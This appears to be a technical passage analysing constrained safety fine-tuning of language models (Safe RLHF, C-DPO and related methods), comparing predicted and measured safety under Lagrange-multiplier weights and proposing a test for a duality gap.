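Huang and colleagues tested whether a weight λ computed from the closed-form dual produces the expected safety after training. They started from Alpaca-7B and used Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, reversing the sign of the cost so that higher scores mean safer responses. For each of eight required changes in average safety, they computed λ from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and trained a model with that weight and β = 0.1. They then scored two responses from each model to every test prompt.

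| λ | Predicted change in safety | Measured change, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within their intervals, one of them on the edge. In the other two cases, the trained model was safer than predicted. On average, the middle of the interval is 0.22 away from the prediction, while the predictions span almost 7 units. The intervals come from bootstrapping, which resamples the evaluation data, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ.

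A wide dent in the achievable set would make safety jump at some weight. Here the largest step between neighbouring weights is about 1.5 units, so any range of safety levels that the weights skip must be narrower than that. A dent could still lie between two neighbours, but there is a simple limit on its depth. Suppose π_λ maximises the penalised objective and stays within the limit. Then it is one of the allowed policies, so v(d) is at least J(π_λ), and

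$$\text{duality gap}\;\le\;g(\lambda)-J(\pi_\lambda)\;=\;\lambda\,\big(d-C(\pi_\lambda)\big).$$

The gap is therefore at most λ times the slack. If a developer required a safety improvement of 3.3, the model trained at λ = 0.90 would exceed it by about 0.6, and the gap would be at most about 0.5 units of reward. If training stopped short of the maximum, the bound grows by the shortfall.

The agreement between prediction and measurement does not show that the trained models reached the theoretical optimum, because β is small. At β = 0.1, a response whose combined score is one unit higher receives e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much weight. Unless the best scores are very close, nearly all the weight in a set of 128 responses goes to the top one, so the prediction is roughly the average safety of the highest-scoring response out of 128. The exact tilt could also give weight to much rarer responses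 that a set of 128 is unlikely to contain.

A second comparison shows that one method can do worse than another even without a duality gap. When GPT-4-turbo judged the outputs, PeCAN, which works from preferences, had a slightly worse trade-off between helpfulness and safety than MoCAN, which uses reward and cost models. Both methods train toward a tilted version of the same reference policy. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to PeCAN's preliminary models, whose log-probabilities predicted human preferences less reliably than the reward and cost models did.

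### Correcting the weight during training

Zhang and colleagues compared this one-shot method with their own, which corrects λ during training, using the same base model, preference dataset and scorers for both. Their method starts from the one-shot value of λ. In each correction, the current model answers 600 prompts 64 times each, and the method then raises or lowers λ according to how far the measured safety is from the required level. The number of corrections equals the number of training epochs in the one-shot method, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

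The experiments required safety improvements of 3 to 9 units. The one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller requirements and exceed the larger ones. With repeated corrections, the models came closer to every required level and were more helpful at the same level of safety.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the one-shot errors to the limits of the network, because the best weight for unrestricted policies need not be the best one for policies that a transformer can represent. The parametrisation bound shows that this is possible, but the experiments of Huang and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. Their errors tended to be in the opposite direction. Their model for a requirement of about 3.5 was safer than predicted, while the models for 4.2 to 5.4 were on average slightly less safe. Both experiments used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so one would expect similar errors if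 the network caused them.

Estimation error is at least as plausible an explanation. With too few responses per prompt, the estimated λ tends to be too high under strict limits, which would make a model exceed the larger requirements. This doesn't explain why the one-shot models fell short of the smaller requirements, but differences in training settings might.

If a better weight removes the error, neither explanation involves a duality gap. However, the corrected models, like those in *Safe RLHF*, were trained under several weights in succession. Only a new run that uses the final λ throughout would show whether that weight is enough by itself.

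Zhang and colleagues also tested two constraints at once. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences, then maximised helpfulness while requiring minimum improvements in harmlessness and humour. Across 14 combinations of requirements, the trained models generally met both and stayed close to the required levels. This is mildly reassuring, because in the earlier example about a named person, no pair of weights could select hedging. With several constraints, the gap is at most the sum of each constraint's weight times its unused slack. The gap is therefore small if a model meets both requirements with little to spare, the weights are moderate, and training has found the maximum.

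### Three weights and a limit of zero

Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO on Llama-2-7B with a limit of zero on average cost. The multiplier λ started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4. They evaluated models on five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. Their ordinary DPO baseline corresponds to λ = 0.

| λ | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |

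A fixed weight of 0.4 thus comes close to the limit. If the model trained at 0.4 maximises the penalised objective, the slack bound gives a gap of at most 0.4 × 0.58, or about 0.23 units of reward. λ also settled, which is weak evidence against a large gap, since it alternated forever in the deterministic refuse–hedge–comply example.

Scoring each model at the other models' weights is a way to check whether training found the maximum. At λ = 0.4, the model trained for that weight scores 4.26 + 0.4 × 0.58 ≈ 4.49, leaving out the KL term. The model trained at λ = 1 scores 2.90 + 0.4 × 9.47 ≈ 6.69, which is 2.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the first model can be optimal at λ = 0.4 only if the second has a KL divergence at least 22 units larger. This is possible for long responses, but the published results table gives only rewards and costs, not KL divergences. If the difference is smaller, training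 at 0.4 failed to find the best policy for that weight, and the bound of 0.23 doesn't hold.

One possible reason for such a failure is how the training pairs were labeled. In theory, C-DPO draws the winner of each pair at random from the Bradley–Terry model, so a slightly better response wins only slightly more than half the time. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always chose the response with the higher r − λc, so the labels contain no information about how much better it was. All runs also used the same random seed, so they cannot show how much the results vary by chance.

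Liu and colleagues' comparison included a published *Safe RLHF* model, which had an average reward of 0.39 and an average cost of −11.64. The model with a fixed weight of 1 was considerably more helpful and almost as safe, whereas Dai and colleagues found the opposite ranking for fixed and adapted weights. But the *Safe RLHF* model and the fixed-weight model had different base models and training algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier either.

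The clearest problem in these results is that the constraint limits only the average cost, so a model can meet it while many of its responses are unsafe. At λ = 0.4, the mean cost is −0.58, below the limit of zero, but the costs of individual responses have a spread of 16.7, presumably a standard deviation. If they were roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the responses would be unsafe. The same estimate gives 22% at λ = 1, but the constraint does not require a λ that large, since the model already meets it at 0.4.

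### What a measured front can reveal

Researchers often plot average helpfulness against average safety for many trained models and look at the shape of the resulting front. If every model maximises a weighted sum, an inward curve in the boundary of the achievable set would show up only as an empty stretch between two groups of models. In Zhang and colleagues' single-constraint experiment, the required safety levels were one unit apart, and the models with corrected weights came close to all of them, leaving no wide empty stretch. However, these models did not each train at a single weight.

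One harmless reason a measured front can curve inwards is that the plot omits the KL term. In the refuse–hedge–comply example with unrestricted policies, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the average cost at λ = 10 is 0.5 and the average reward is 4.84. The model almost always complies when λ is very low and almost always refuses when it is very high, and the line between those two points gives a reward of about 5 at a cost of 0.5. The plot of reward against cost therefore has a dent of about 0.16, although the duality gap is zero. Subtracting the KL penalty from the reward removes the dent, because the even mixture of the two extreme policies is much closer to the reference policy than either of them.

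The two-constraint results of Zhang and colleagues appear to contain dents of this size. A model required to improve harmlessness by 0.20 and humour by 0.20 improved helpfulness by 1.11, and one required to improve them by 0.30 and 1.20 improved helpfulness by 0.84. If both models met their requirements exactly, taking three-quarters of responses from the first and the rest from the second would improve harmlessness by 0.225, humour by 0.45 and helpfulness by 1.04. The model trained for the looser requirements of 0.10 and 0.45 improved helpfulness by only 0.90.

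The shortfall of 0.14 is weak evidence of a gap. The helpfulness figures have no error bars, the models only approximately met their requirements, and the comparison leaves out the KL term. The comparison also depends heavily on one model, from the run at 0.30 and 1.20. Without it, the best mixture of the others improves helpfulness by 0.93, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.03.

### A test that could find a gap

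A convincing test would have to find a policy that weighted sums miss, using another method under the same conditions. RePO penalises each unsafe response and so enforces a different constraint, which means its better safety figures aren't evidence of such a policy.

The prompts should be of one kind, such as requests that the model tends either to answer fully or to refuse. With many unrelated prompts, a model can comply with some and refuse others, which may nearly close the gap. The developer would fix the base model, scorers, KL coefficient β and limit d, and then take the following steps:

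1. Estimate the dual bound from reference samples with formula (7). For each prompt, the estimate of β log Z_λ lies between the best penalised score in the sample and that score minus β log K. With 128 responses and β = 0.1, this range is only 0.49 wide, but the estimate tends to be too low because the sample misses rare, high-scoring responses. Responses from a trained policy π can reduce this error, since

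$$Z_\lambda(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\right]$$

   for any policy that gives every response of the reference policy some probability.

2. Train at closely spaced weights around any jump in average cost, with several random seeds at each. Some runs should start from the more cautious neighbouring model and some from the more compliant one. Record the KL divergence as well as the reward and cost, and score every model at every weight. The highest score at a given λ is the best available estimate of the network's own dual function.

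3. Train with the rectified penalty (9) or the augmented Lagrangian at the same limit, with the same computing budget and number of seeds. If this method adapts a multiplier, train again from the start with λ fixed at its final value.

Huang and colleagues needed about 15 hours on one GPU for each model. Running twelve weights with five seeds each would therefore take about 900 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a research group.

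The bound from reference samples is not enough to identify a gap. It applies to unrestricted policies, so a trained model can fall short of it because the network cannot represent the best policy or because training did not find the network's best weights. Comparing trained models is more informative.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A fixed weight meets the limit and matches the other method's objective | The earlier weights were badly chosen |
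| At some weight, a model trained in another way scores higher than the models trained for that weight | Training did not find the maximum |
| The other method meets the limit and reaches the line between the neighbouring fixed-weight models, while seeds at one weight end on both sides of the limit | Several policies tie at that weight |
| The other method beats every fixed-weight model within the limit but stays below that line | A duality gap |

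Differences between methods have to be larger than seed variation alone would produce. If the objective had a standard deviation of 0.3 across seeds, for example, each method would need about 18 seeds for a difference of 0.2 to equal two standard errors.

Even the last result in the table would leave some doubt, because the other method might also have missed a better policy. If the two neighbouring models have average costs on either side of the limit, the developer can look for that policy by training a single network to imitate a random choice between them. The training data mixes their responses in the proportion that just meets the limit. If the network meets the limit and its objective reaches the line between the two models, there is no gap at that limit. If it repeatedly fails to do so, even with more data and longer training, the case for a gap is much stronger.
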